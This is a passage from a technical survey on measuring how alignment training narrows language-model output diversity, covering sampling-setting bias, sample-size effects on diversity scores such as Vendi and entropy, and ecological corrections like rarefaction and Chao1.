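Even a good protocol can favour one side if researchers spend more effort tuning that side. The dispute over min-p, an alternative to nucleus sampling, is one example. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced min-p, which discards every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, a top token at 0.4 sets the cut-off at 0.04, and a top token at 0.97 sets it at 0.097. At this fraction and T = 1, min-p would keep all the base model's tokens in the four-token example from the previous section, but only one of the aligned model's.

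Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures, on question-answering, mathematics and creative-writing tests and in human ratings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined that evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that the original analysis of the human ratings had omitted some of the data and misused statistical tests. When they reanalysed the ratings, min-p did not beat the older methods on quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. They also ran a much larger sweep of the automatic tests, in which min-p had no advantage once each method had the same number of settings to choose from.

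Testing a method at more settings gives it an advantage, because the best of many noisy results is usually a lucky one. If two methods are equally good and each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of six settings will score about 1.3 points too high on average, and the best of thirty about 2.0 points too high. The method tested at thirty settings will therefore appear about 0.8 points better on average.

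The same bias can affect comparisons of base and aligned models. Developers expect people to use the aligned version, so they have probably tuned its recommended settings more carefully than the base model's. A sweep can also be uneven if most of its temperatures suit one model and only a few suit the other. Researchers can limit the problem by testing the same number of plausible settings for each model, choosing each model's best setting on one set of prompts and reporting its scores on another.

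## Why diversity scores depend on the number of outputs per prompt

Researchers also have to choose K, the number of outputs they draw per prompt, and published comparisons use very different values. *The Alignment Tax* used ten, Karouzos and colleagues sixteen, Schaeffer and colleagues fifty, and Cheng and colleagues a hundred. Most diversity scores change with K because it affects how much of the model's range the researcher sees, even though it doesn't change what the model writes.

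Using more prompts doesn't solve the problem. Averaging over 1,000 prompts instead of 100 reduces random error, but if a small K biases every prompt's score in the same direction, the average is just as biased. The table shows the direction of the bias for each kind of score, assuming the outputs are independent draws from the model.

| Score | As K grows, the average score | Value it approaches |
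|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance, without self-pairs | stays the same | the model's average distance |
| Mean pairwise distance, with self-pairs | rises slightly | the model's average distance |
| Entropy of the sampled answers | rises | the model's entropy |
| Vendi score | rises, but never above K | the model's Vendi score |
| Number of different outputs | rises | the number of possible outputs |
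| Share of outputs that are different | falls | zero, if the possible outputs are limited |
| Self-BLEU against all other outputs | rises | 1, the score for exact copies |

Word-repetition ratios computed on joined outputs also fall as K grows, because of the joined-text effect described earlier.

### Scores that average over pairs

The expected mean pairwise distance is the same for any number of outputs K ≥ 2. Any two independent outputs to a prompt have the same expected distance D, so the average over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs also has expected value D. A smaller K only makes the score noisier.

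This holds only if the software never compares an output with itself. Some formulas average over all K² entries of the similarity matrix, including the K entries that pair each output with itself and have a distance of zero. The expected score is then

D × (K − 1) / K

IntDiv, a score for sets of molecules that Friedman and Dieng compare with the Vendi score, averages the distances between all pairs of outputs, including each output paired with itself. Those self-pairs have a distance of zero, so with K outputs the score is the true mean distance multiplied by (K − 1)/K. This makes it 20% too small at K = 5, 6% at K = 16 and 2% at K = 50. The factor cancels out of a ratio between two models if K is the same for both. But suppose a researcher draws five outputs from a base model with a true mean distance of 0.25 and fifty from an aligned model with a true mean distance of 0.20. The scores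 will be 0.200 and 0.196, so a 20% drop in diversity will look like a 2% drop.

How K affects a BLEU score depends on how the software handles the references. Pairwise BLEU averages the score over pairs of outputs, so K doesn't bias it. Self-BLEU compares each output with all the others at once, so every extra reference adds chances to match. In the earlier example of unrelated 100-word outputs drawn evenly from 1,000 words, the share of an output's words that occur in the others rises from 10% at K = 2 to 33% at K = 5, 59% at K = 10 and 78% at K = 16, only because there are more references. Two papers can both report "Self-BLEU" but use scores that respond differently to K.

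### Entropy estimated from a sample

Researchers who can't see a model's probabilities can still estimate its entropy from its answers. They group answers that mean the same thing and use each group's share of the sample as its probability. The resulting entropy is too low on average. If the model has S possible answers and K is large,

average sample entropy ≈ true entropy − (S − 1) / (2K)

Entropy calculated from K outputs is too low on average, by about (S − 1)/(2K), where S is the number of possible answers. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) trace this approximation to work by Miller in 1955. The bias arises because an answer's share of the sample varies around its true probability p, with variance p(1 − p)/K. The function −p log p curves downwards, so this variation lowers its average value by about half the variance times the curvature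 1/p, which is (1 − p)/(2K). Adding this up over all S answers gives (S − 1)/(2K).

A model that chooses evenly between two answers has an entropy of 0.693 nats. At K = 10, the formula predicts an average sample entropy of 0.643, and the exact figure is 0.640. But the formula fails when K is small relative to S. With 100 equally likely answers and K = 5, it predicts a shortfall of 9.9 nats, although the true entropy is only 4.6. When K is that small, the more important limit is that the entropy of K outputs can't exceed log K, which is 1.6 nats for five outputs.

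The shortfall in sample entropy grows with S, the number of possible answers, so it is larger for the more diverse model and doesn't cancel when both models use the same K. With K = 10 outputs per prompt, sample entropy falls below the true entropy by an average of 2.4 nats for a model with 100 equally likely answers and 0.5 nats for a model with ten.

### A model with 100 answers and a model with 10

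The number of different outputs shows most clearly what a small K does to a comparison. Suppose a base model picks evenly from 100 possible answers to a prompt, and its aligned version picks evenly from 10. The vocabulary formula given earlier applies if outputs replace words, so the expected number of different answers among K outputs is

S × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K]

| K | Base model (100 answers) | Aligned model (10 answers) | Ratio |
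|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Suppose a base model has 100 equally likely answers to a prompt, and training leaves the aligned model with 10. The true ratio of distinct answers is 10, but the measured ratio is only 1.2 when K, the number of outputs per prompt, is 5. Training has removed 90% of the possible answers, but the measured loss is 16% at K = 5, 32% at K = 10 and 84% at K = 100. Five outputs can contain at most five different answers, and the aligned model already averages 4.1, so a sample this small can't show the base model's other 95 answers. The ratio reaches 9 at about 230 outputs.

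Dividing the count by K gives the share of different outputs. At K = 5, this share is 0.98 for the base model and 0.82 for the aligned model, and at K = 100 it is 0.63 and 0.10. The division doesn't change the ratio between the models at each K, but it makes both seem less diverse as the researcher draws more outputs.

One study of these models could therefore correctly report a ratio of 1.5 with ten outputs per prompt, and another 6.3 with a hundred. At K = 100, a model that picks evenly from 50 answers averages 43.4 different ones, so the ratio between the base model and this model is also about 1.5. A ratio of 1.5 can thus mean a tenfold narrowing at K = 10 or a twofold narrowing at K = 100, so ratios from studies with different K are not comparable.

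In *The Alignment Tax*, the base model averaged 9.26 groups of answers in 10 outputs per question (K = 10) and the aligned model averaged 3.58, a ratio of 2.6. If every group were equally likely and every question had the same number of groups, these averages would imply about 58 possible groups for the base model and about 3.75 for the aligned model, a ratio of more than 15. This calculation shows that a ratio of 2.6 at K = 10 is compatible with a much larger underlying ratio, but it does not estimate the true loss of diversity, because real answers are not equally likely and questions differ.

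With a large K, the count measures how many answers are possible at all, however rare, which isn't always what a researcher wants to know. Suppose a third model gives one answer 90% of the time and spreads the other 10% evenly over 99 rarer answers. Its effective number of answers is only 2.2. At K = 10, it averages 2.0 different answers, compared with the aligned model's 6.5. At K = 100, it averages 10.5 and overtakes the aligned model, and with thousands of outputs it would match the base model.

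Mean pairwise distance does not depend on K, the number of outputs per prompt, but it levels off as the range of answers widens. If different answers are completely dissimilar, a tenfold narrowing of that range lowers the distance by only 9%, from 0.99 for the base model to 0.90 for the aligned one.

### The Vendi score and its ceiling

Because the Vendi score can't exceed K, the number of outputs per prompt, a high score from a small sample can be misread. In one test by Friedman and Dieng, captions that five people wrote for the same image scored 4.88 on average, out of a possible 5. Friedman and Dieng take this to mean that the five captions are almost completely dissimilar, but the score doesn't show how many different captions people could write. A source that picks evenly from 100 unrelated answers scores about 4.86 with five samples, and one that picks evenly from 1,000 scores about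 4.99.

When any two outputs are either identical or completely different, the Vendi score is the exponential of the sample entropy, so it has the same bias. The typical scores for the two models above (the exponential of the average entropy) are as follows.

| K | Base model | Aligned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 56.6 | 9.6 | 5.9 |

Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows, for any source and any similarity function that gives each output a similarity of 1 with itself. This logarithm is the entropy of the eigenvalues of a matrix that averages one term per output. Leaving out each of n + 1 outputs in turn gives n + 1 smaller samples, and the average of their matrices is the matrix for the full sample. Entropy is concave, meaning that the entropy of an average is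 at least the average of the entropies, so the full sample has at least as much entropy as the smaller ones have on average.

The Vendi score can keep rising with K even when outputs resemble one another and the score is far below its ceiling of K. Suppose every output to a prompt expresses a new idea and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.7, about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found between different ideas for the same prompt. The matrix then has one eigenvalue of (1 + 0.7(K − 1))/K and K − 1 eigenvalues of 0.3/K. The Vendi score is 2.4 at K = 5, 3.2 at K = 10, 5.8 at K = 50 and 7.2 at K = 100, while the mean pairwise distance stays at 0.3.

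### How many samples the Vendi score needs to settle

Two studies have examined how large a sample must be before the Vendi score stops rising. The answer depends on the similarity function. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, compared cosine similarity with the Gaussian kernel, which turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity:

similarity = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

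With cosine similarity, the number of nonzero eigenvalues can't exceed the number of embedding dimensions, so the Vendi score has a second ceiling that doesn't depend on K. Ospanov and Farnia prove that the sample size needed for the score to settle grows with the number of dimensions. On ImageNet photographs with 768-dimensional embeddings, the score had almost settled by 5,000 images. The Gaussian kernel has no such ceiling, and its score was still growing considerably at 20,000 images. With this kernel, the researcher chooses σ, which sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. Computation time grows with the cube of the sample size, so researchers rarely use larger samples.

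Farnia and colleagues found the same with a Gaussian kernel on three image collections, where the scores of real images were still rising at 20,000 images. They also sampled from artificial distributions with 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 equally likely values and found that the exponential of the sample entropy fell further below its true value when there were more possible values. But when the samples were equally large, images from the generative models scored below real ones at every size they tested.

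Ospanov and Farnia propose a truncated Vendi score that settles sooner. It keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and raises each by the same amount so that they sum to one again:

λᵢ′ = λᵢ + (1 − λ₁ − … − λₜ) / t

The score is the exponential of the entropy of these adjusted values. With t = 10,000, it settled shortly after 10,000 samples even with the Gaussian kernel. They also prove that a related score, the Rényi kernel entropy (RKE) score, converges for every similarity function:

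RKE = 1 / Σᵢ λᵢ²

It gives more weight to large eigenvalues than the Vendi score does, so rare kinds of output affect it less. On ImageNet, it nearly converged with fewer than 10,000 images.

Most of these experiments used images. Ospanov and Farnia also tested videos and a collection of 400,000 paragraphs that GPT-4 wrote about 100 countries, with similar results for both kernels. Even the text experiment measured one large collection, not a few outputs to the same prompt, so the sample sizes at which the scores settled are weak evidence about scores at K = 10 or K = 50. The proof that the expected log Vendi score rises with sample size still applies at these values of K, because it holds for any kind of data and any sample size.

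The convergence guarantees don't help at small K either. The guarantee for the RKE score bounds the error in RKE^(−1/2), which always lies between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence, the bound is √(118/K), or about 1.5 at K = 50, which is larger than any possible error. The guarantee for the ordinary Vendi score with cosine similarity applies only with about 870 or more samples.

Truncating the score at the top 10,000 eigenvalues doesn't remove its dependence on sample size. A sample of 16 outputs has at most 16 nonzero eigenvalues, so the truncation changes nothing. Truncating at 5 would give a steadier score, but the score could never exceed 5, so models with more variety than that would look alike.

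The RKE score is biased at small K for the same reason as the mean pairwise distance with self-pairs, because its sum includes each output's similarity with itself. If m is the average squared similarity between different outputs, the score is approximately

1 / [1/K + m(K − 1)/K]

At K = 5, this gives 4.8 for the model with 100 answers and 3.6 for the model with 10. At K = 10, it gives 9.2 and 5.3.

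### Language-model studies that vary K

Three studies have varied the number of outputs from language models, though none of them compares a base model with its aligned version.

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a reasoning model gives more varied English answers if it reasons in other languages first. The study counted different answers with a classifier that compares each answer with the earlier ones and starts a new group if it matches none. With 15 outputs per prompt (K = 15) and a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3-8B averaged about 4.3 different answers per prompt on one set of open-ended questions when it always reasoned in English, and about 6.6 when it used a different language each time.

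They then varied K from 1 to 200, this time choosing the language at random from about 100 for the mixed-language condition. The number of different answers grew more and more slowly in every condition, but it slowed less when the languages varied, so the advantage of mixing languages kept growing. This is the pattern in the example of 100 and 10 answers, here with the same model in both conditions. A study that stopped at 15 outputs would have understated the benefit of mixing languages for someone who draws 200.

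The slowdown alone doesn't establish that achievable diversity has an upper bound, though Xu and Zhang interpret it as a sign of one. If a model has many rare answers, the number of different answers keeps growing, but more and more slowly, as the number of different words does in a growing text. Their main score, the number of different answers divided by the number of outputs per prompt (K), also makes results hard to compare across studies, because the number of different answers grows more slowly than K. The same model would score lower at K = 200 than at K = 15.

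Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning. Researchers use it to detect unreliable answers, usually with ten samples per question. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates at the usual sample sizes were too low on average. It compared estimates from 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 samples, drawn from five instruction-tuned models at T = 1, with a reference value that used 100 samples and the models' own probabilities.

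At K = 10, the mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68 on questions with one correct answer that require combining several facts, and between 1.64 and 2.04 on biomedical questions with up to 15 accepted answers. The biomedical figures correspond to a typical error of about 1.3 to 1.4 nats, or a factor of roughly four in the effective number of answers. This fits the formula, in which the shortfall grows with the number of possible answers. But on a small set of questions with up to 722 acceptable kinds of answer, three of the five models had mean squared errors below 0.7. The true errors may be larger, because a reference based on 100 samples can also miss rare answers.

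McCabe and colleagues also calculated that, if the frequencies of the groups follow Zipf's law, ten samples should miss at least one group on average once there are more than four. The expected number of missing groups is 0.5 with four groups and 1.0 with five. A base model answering an open-ended prompt probably produces far more than five groups, so its entropy at K = 10 should fall further below the true value than its aligned version's does.

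Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that the model with the highest diversity score can change as K grows. They prompted models to list as many valid answers as possible and added up the quality scores of the distinct answers. The table shows these totals for two models on 92 open-ended prompts, as a percentage of the highest total possible with 200 answers.

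| Answers drawn | Llama, 8 billion parameters | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| 200 | 26.1 | 24.8 |

GPT-4o was 21% ahead at 20 answers and 5% behind at 200. The final gap is small and the published figures have no margins of error, so the reversal could be due to chance, but the lead clearly shrank. Some differences between models were more stable. Liu and colleagues report that two medium-sized models consistently did better on these prompts than much larger and much smaller ones.

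The answers in this study were not independent, because a model that lists answers has its earlier ones in context and can avoid repeating them. On another set of prompts, the average model gave 27.8 different answers out of 50 when listing them and 13.7 when asked for one random answer at a time. The formulas in this section apply only to independent outputs, so they would predict too few different answers for a list.

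Taking too many samples can also hide a difference when the set of valid answers is small. Liu and colleagues asked 23 questions with fixed answer lists, such as naming a country in North America. After ten answers, the Llama model had covered 48.0% of the valid answers and GPT-4o 48.2%. After 100, both had covered more than 92%, which left little room for a difference.

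## Correcting for sample size and choosing how many outputs to draw

Ecologists face the same problem when they count species. A survey that catches more beetles finds more species, so the count depends on both the size of the survey and the variety in the forest. The corrections ecologists use also work for language models, treating each output as a beetle and each distinct answer as a species.

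Suppose a researcher asks a base model and its aligned version to suggest a destination for a summer trip and draws 20 answers from each. The table shows how often each destination came up.

| Model | Times each destination appeared | Different destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 11 |
| Aligned | 12, 5, 2, 1 | 4 |

### Reducing every sample to the same size

If another study drew only ten answers per prompt, its counts are not comparable with these. The researcher could pick ten of the 20 answers at random, but the result would depend on luck. Rarefaction gives the average over every possible subset of m outputs:

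expected different answers = V − Σᵢ C(K − xᵢ, m) / C(K, m)

V is the number of different answers in the full sample, and xᵢ is how often answer i appeared. Each term in the sum is the chance that the subset misses answer i. With m = 10, a destination that appeared once has a 50% chance of being missed, and one that appeared five times has a 1.6% chance. These chances add up to 3.8 across all the base model's destinations, so ten answers should contain 7.2 different destinations on average. HD-D uses the same calculation for words.

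Resampling can produce the rarefaction curve for any diversity index, including those without such a formula (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014, *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*). For the Vendi score, this means scoring many random subsets of m outputs and averaging the results.

Rarefaction corrects for unequal sample sizes, but it can't recover a difference that a small sample hides. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, reanalysed beetle catches from two tropical sites. Second-growth forest yielded 140 species among 976 beetles, and old-growth forest yielded 112 among 237. Rarefied to 237 beetles each, the old-growth catch had 1.6 times as many species, but rarefied to ten beetles each, both catches had an expected 8.69 species.

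### Comparing samples that are equally complete

Chao and Jost recommend comparing samples of equal completeness instead. They measure completeness by coverage, the total probability of the answers that have already appeared. If coverage is 0.7, the next output will be a new answer 30% of the time. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it from the sample alone:

coverage ≈ 1 − f₁ / K

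Here f₁ is the number of answers that appeared exactly once. The estimate works because an output's answer is missing from the other outputs only if it appeared once, which is true of f₁ of the K outputs. The estimate is 1 − 6/20 = 0.70 for the base model and 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 for the aligned one. A refined version that Chao and Jost use also uses the number of answers that appeared twice, and gives 0.715 and 0.955.

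Twenty outputs therefore cover nearly all of what the aligned model would say, but much less of what the base model would. To compare the models at equal coverage, the researcher shrinks the aligned sample until its estimated coverage falls to about 0.71, the same as the base sample's. The aligned sample is then down to three outputs, which contain 2.0 different destinations on average. At equal coverage, the base model has 5.5 times as many destinations as the aligned one, instead of 2.75 times.

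The earlier example of a base model with 100 equally likely answers and an aligned model with 10 shows why comparing at equal coverage is fairer. Ten outputs cover 65% of the aligned model's probability and contain 6.5 different answers. The base model needs 105 outputs to reach the same coverage, and they contain 65 different answers. That is 10 times as many, which is the correct ratio, whereas drawing ten outputs from each model gave a ratio of 1.5.

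For the beetles, the ratio at 65% coverage was 3.6 instead of 1.6. But the ratio can also depend on the coverage level. In Chao and Jost's comparison of birds in woodland and heath, it was 1.97 at 75% coverage and 1.73 at 99.5%. Researchers should therefore report the level they used and, if possible, check a second one.

### Estimating the answers that never appeared

Chao1 estimates how many different answers a model can give, including those missing from the sample. Chao, Colwell and colleagues (2009), in *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators*, give the formula as

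Chao1 = V + f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of answers that appeared exactly twice. For the base model, f₁ is 6 and f₂ is 3, so the estimate is 11 + 36/6 = 17 destinations. For the aligned model it is 4.5.

The formula follows from two of Turing's results. The unseen destinations have a combined probability of about f₁/K, or 0.30 for the base model. A destination that appeared once has a typical probability of about 2f₂/(K × f₁), or 0.05. If the unseen destinations were each that likely, there would be 0.30/0.05 = 6 of them. They are probably rarer than that, so there are probably more than 6, which is why Chao1 is a lower bound.

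The bound can be far below the true number of answers. The model described earlier gives one answer 90% of the time and spreads the rest over 99 rarer ones. A typical sample of 20 outputs has 18 copies of the common answer and two rare ones. No answer appears exactly twice, so the bound needs a substitute formula, V + f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, which gives 4 instead of 100. The coverage estimate, 0.90, is almost exactly right, although the sample contains only 3% of the possible answers.

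McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the share of possible answers that have appeared, rather than the total probability of those answers. They estimate the number of possible answers by dividing the number observed by the Good-Turing estimate. This works if all answers are about equally likely, but for this model it gives a total of 3.3.

Both estimates break down when almost every output is unique. The table shows what happens if the 20 outputs are all different, or if one or two pairs match.

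| Matching pairs among 20 outputs | Estimated coverage | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 210 |
| One | 0.10 | 181 |
| Two | 0.20 | 82 |

One more match can cut the estimate by more than half. With no matches, the estimate of 210 comes entirely from the substitute formula. Twenty draws from 210 equally likely answers are all different 39% of the time, and twenty draws from a million almost always are, so we can't tell from a sample with no matches whether there are 210 possible answers or a million.

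Base models can produce samples in which every answer falls into a different group. In *The Alignment Tax*, the base model averaged 9.26 groups in ten answers, so at least 26% of the questions must have produced ten different groups. For those questions, the estimated coverage is zero, and the aligned model has no equally complete sample to compare with.

### Correcting entropy

The Miller-Madow correction adds the approximate shortfall described earlier back to the sample entropy:

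corrected entropy = sample entropy + (V − 1) / (2K)

For the base model's destinations, this raises the entropy from 2.22 to 2.47 nats and the effective number of destinations from 9.2 to 11.8. The correction is too small when many answers are missing from the sample, because it uses the number of answers observed in place of the true number, which is unknown. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) cites a proof by Paninski that the correction's worst-case error doesn't vanish if K grows only in proportion to the number of possible answers.

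The Chao-Shen estimator uses coverage instead. With C as the estimated coverage and qᵢ = C × xᵢ/K,

corrected entropy = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ / [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^K]

Multiplying by C lowers the probabilities of the observed answers to leave some probability for the unseen ones. The denominator is the chance that an answer with probability qᵢ appears in the sample at least once. For a destination that appeared once, the estimated probability falls from 0.05 to 0.035, and the chance of appearing is 0.51. Dividing by 0.51 roughly doubles the destination's term, which compensates for similar destinations that the sample missed. The corrected entropy is 2.69 nats, an effective number of 14.7.

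Hausser and Strimmer (2008), in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator*, compared nine entropy estimators on simulated data with 1,000 possible values and samples of 10 to 10,000. Miller-Madow helped little and was among the worst in three of the four kinds of distribution. Chao-Shen was among the three best in all four. Both remain standard baselines, for example in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026).

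McCabe and colleagues tested the Chao-Shen estimator on language models with ten answers per question. Its mean squared error was lower than that of uncorrected entropy in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On the biomedical questions, it reduced the error from at least 1.64 to between 0.96 and 1.31, but estimates of the effective number of answers were still typically off by about a factor of three.

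Chao-Shen is undefined when every answer is unique, because C is then zero. McCabe and colleagues propose a hybrid that, when that happens, estimates the number of answers from a classifier's scores for how strongly the texts imply one another. The hybrid further reduced the error on the biomedical questions, to between 0.69 and 0.83. The study included no base models, so it doesn't show how well either estimator works on them.

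### Free text and the sorting rule

All of the corrections above except resampling require sorting outputs into classes. This is easy for destinations, but two stories are almost never identical, so the researcher needs a rule for when they count as the same. McCabe and colleagues group answers that imply each other. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as the same.

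The rule may also need to change with the task. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained a separate classifier for mathematical solutions because NoveltyBench uses creative prompts.

Sorting errors have a large effect on the corrections because the corrections depend on the rarest answers. If a classifier wrongly counted a destination that appeared twice in the base model's list as two different destinations, the number of different destinations would rise from 11 to 12, but Chao1 would rise from 17 to 28.

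### What scores based on pairs offer

Mean pairwise distance avoids the sorting step and, without self-pairs, has no bias from small K. Researchers who want an effective number of answers can also base it on pairs. It is the inverse of the probability that two outputs match:

match probability = Σᵢ xᵢ(xᵢ − 1) / [K(K − 1)]

For the base model, 32 of the 380 ordered pairs match. The probability of a match is therefore 0.084, and the effective number is 11.9. The usual calculation gives 7.7 because it squares each answer's share of the sample, which counts every output as a match for itself. The next table compares the corrections.

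| Measure | Base, before and after | Aligned, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Different destinations, Chao1 | 11 → 17 | 4 → 4.5 |
| Effective number from entropy, Miller-Madow | 9.2 → 11.8 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Effective number from entropy, Chao-Shen | 9.2 → 14.7 | 2.8 → 3.2 |
| Effective number from matching pairs | 7.7 → 11.9 | 2.3 → 2.5 |

Every correction widens the gap between the models, because the base model's sample is less complete.

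For free text, researchers can replace exact matches between outputs with squared similarities between their embeddings, which gives the RKE score with self-pairs excluded. This still works when every output is unique.

However, a measure based on pairs of outputs mostly reflects common answers. The model that gives one answer 90% of the time has an effective number of 1.23. If training removed all 99 of its rare answers, the number would fall only to 1.

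### More prompts or more outputs

Corrections reduce bias, but a score can be unbiased and still imprecise. With N prompts and K outputs per prompt, the variance of the average score is roughly

variance ≈ between-prompt variance / N + within-prompt variance / (N × K)

The between-prompt variance measures how much the model's true score differs from prompt to prompt. The within-prompt variance measures how much the score depends on which outputs the model happened to produce. Suppose these are 0.01 and 0.02 for a mean pairwise distance.

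| Prompts (N) | Outputs per prompt (K) | Total outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.003 |

With 100 prompts and ten outputs each, drawing ten times as many outputs per prompt barely reduces the standard error, while using ten times as many prompts cuts it by about two-thirds. For a fixed total number of outputs, more prompts always give a more precise average, because the variance from sampling outputs depends only on the total, while the variance from differences between prompts shrinks as prompts are added.

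Drawing more outputs per prompt helps when the researcher can't get more prompts and the within-prompt variance is large. If that variance were 0.2 and there were 100 prompts, raising the number of outputs per prompt (K) from 10 to 100 would lower the standard error from 0.017 to 0.011. A larger K may also be necessary to reduce bias.

Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison more precise. The researcher can subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt, which removes variation that affects both, such as lower diversity on prompts that allow few answers.

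### Resampling whole prompts

Ten outputs form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent. Each output belongs to nine of them, so one unusual output raises nine distances at once. Pairs from one prompt also share its topic. If the distances in the example with 100 prompts and ten outputs per prompt have a standard deviation of 0.15, treating all 4,500 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.002, about a fifth of the correct value.

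Ecologists have a similar problem, because they usually collect beetles in traps rather than one at a time. Chao, Colwell and colleagues point out that the traps, not the individual animals, are the independent samples. In a diversity study, the prompts play the part of the traps. A researcher can calculate a confidence interval by resampling them, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Compute the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt.
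2. Draw N prompts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the differences for the drawn prompts.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Resampling outputs with replacement within a prompt would bias the diversity score downward, because the resample would contain exact copies. With ten outputs, an average of one in ten resampled pairs would compare an output with itself, lowering the mean pairwise distance by 10%. Resampling prompts avoids this, but it is unreliable with very few prompts, such as the seven behind the 70 stories in *Diverse, not Short*.

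Chao, Gotelli and colleagues warn that one kind of variance for rarefied counts measures only the variation between subsets of the existing sample, so it shrinks to zero as the subset approaches the full sample. An interval based on this variance leaves out the uncertainty about what a new sample would contain.

### How NoveltyBench fixes the number of outputs

NoveltyBench avoids unequal samples by drawing the same number of independent outputs per prompt from every model (K = 10), at T = 1. Of its 1,100 prompts, the researchers wrote 100, such as a request for a riddle, and took 1,000 from WildChat. A classifier groups equivalent outputs into classes by comparing each new output with a random member of every existing class. An output that matches none starts a new class. The score is the average number of classes per prompt.

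Zhang and colleagues changed K to eight for one experiment. Eight of them answered each of the 100 prompts, so they drew eight outputs per prompt from each model they compared with the human answers. They describe the human answers as a rough lower bound on human diversity, because all eight people worked or studied at the same institution.

A second score, utility, gives each new class a quality rating from 1 to 10 and less weight to later outputs:

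utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − p^K)] × Σᵢ p^(i − 1) × (quality of output i if it starts a new class, otherwise 0)

Here p = 0.8 is the assumed chance that the user asks for another output. With K = 10, the first output has 22% of the weight and the tenth has 3%. Even with unlimited outputs, the first ten would have 89% of the weight, so utility is much less sensitive to K than the number of classes is.

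Drawing ten outputs works well for the 20 aligned models that Zhang and colleagues tested, which averaged between 1.76 and 6.74 classes. It works less well for base models, which can come close to the maximum of ten. The base version of Llama-3-8B did so when Wang and colleagues used the same procedure in their WildChat comparison.

Classifier errors can also narrow the range of scores. The classifier's accuracy on 100 test pairs was 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. If it mislabeled one pair in five, independently each time, a model that always gives the same idea would average about 2.0 classes, and a model that gives ten different ideas would average about 5.5. A tenfold difference would then look less than threefold. The real errors can't follow this pattern exactly, because the base model scored well above 5.5, but they could still distort comparisons.

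NoveltyBench's table of scores has no confidence intervals. If the number of classes varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error over 1,100 prompts would be 0.06. GPT-4o's score of 2.88 would then be indistinguishable from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's 2.83 but clearly lower than Llama-3.1-8B's 5.24.

### Choosing K

The right number of outputs depends on the aim of the comparison.

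| Aim | Outputs per prompt |
|---|---|
| Measure the variety a user gets from k answers | Exactly k, with no correction for unseen answers |
| Measure the average difference between outputs | Five to ten, with as many prompts as possible |
| Estimate entropy or the Vendi score | As many as the budget allows, at several values of K to see whether the score has settled |
| Estimate how far training narrowed the range of answers | Enough for both models to reach the same coverage, usually more for the base model |
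| Compare with a published score | The published K, by drawing that many or by rarefaction |

Chao and Jost suggest matching coverage by choosing a target in advance and sampling each community until it reaches that target, so no data has to be discarded. For language models, this means drawing more outputs from the less predictable model.

A small pilot on the base model can show how many outputs that might take. Chao, Colwell and colleagues estimate the extra outputs needed to find a share g of all the answers as

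extra outputs ≈ [K × f₁ / (2f₂)] × log[U / ((1 − g) × Chao1)]

where U is the estimated number of unseen answers. The base model's 20 destinations have U = 6 and a Chao1 of 17, so finding 90% of them would take about 25 more outputs. Finding all of them would take about 82 more by a related formula. Both figures are minimums, because Chao1 is a lower bound.

If nearly every output in the pilot is unique, the formula is as unreliable as Chao1, and the number of outputs needed is probably too large to be practical. The researcher can then use a score that compares pairs of outputs, or sort the outputs into broader categories, such as stories with the same central conflict instead of the same full plot.

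## How much of the reported loss of diversity remains under controls

Output length, temperature and the number of outputs per prompt (K) also interact, so a study that holds one fixed can still wrongly attribute the effect of another to training.

### How the three factors affect one another

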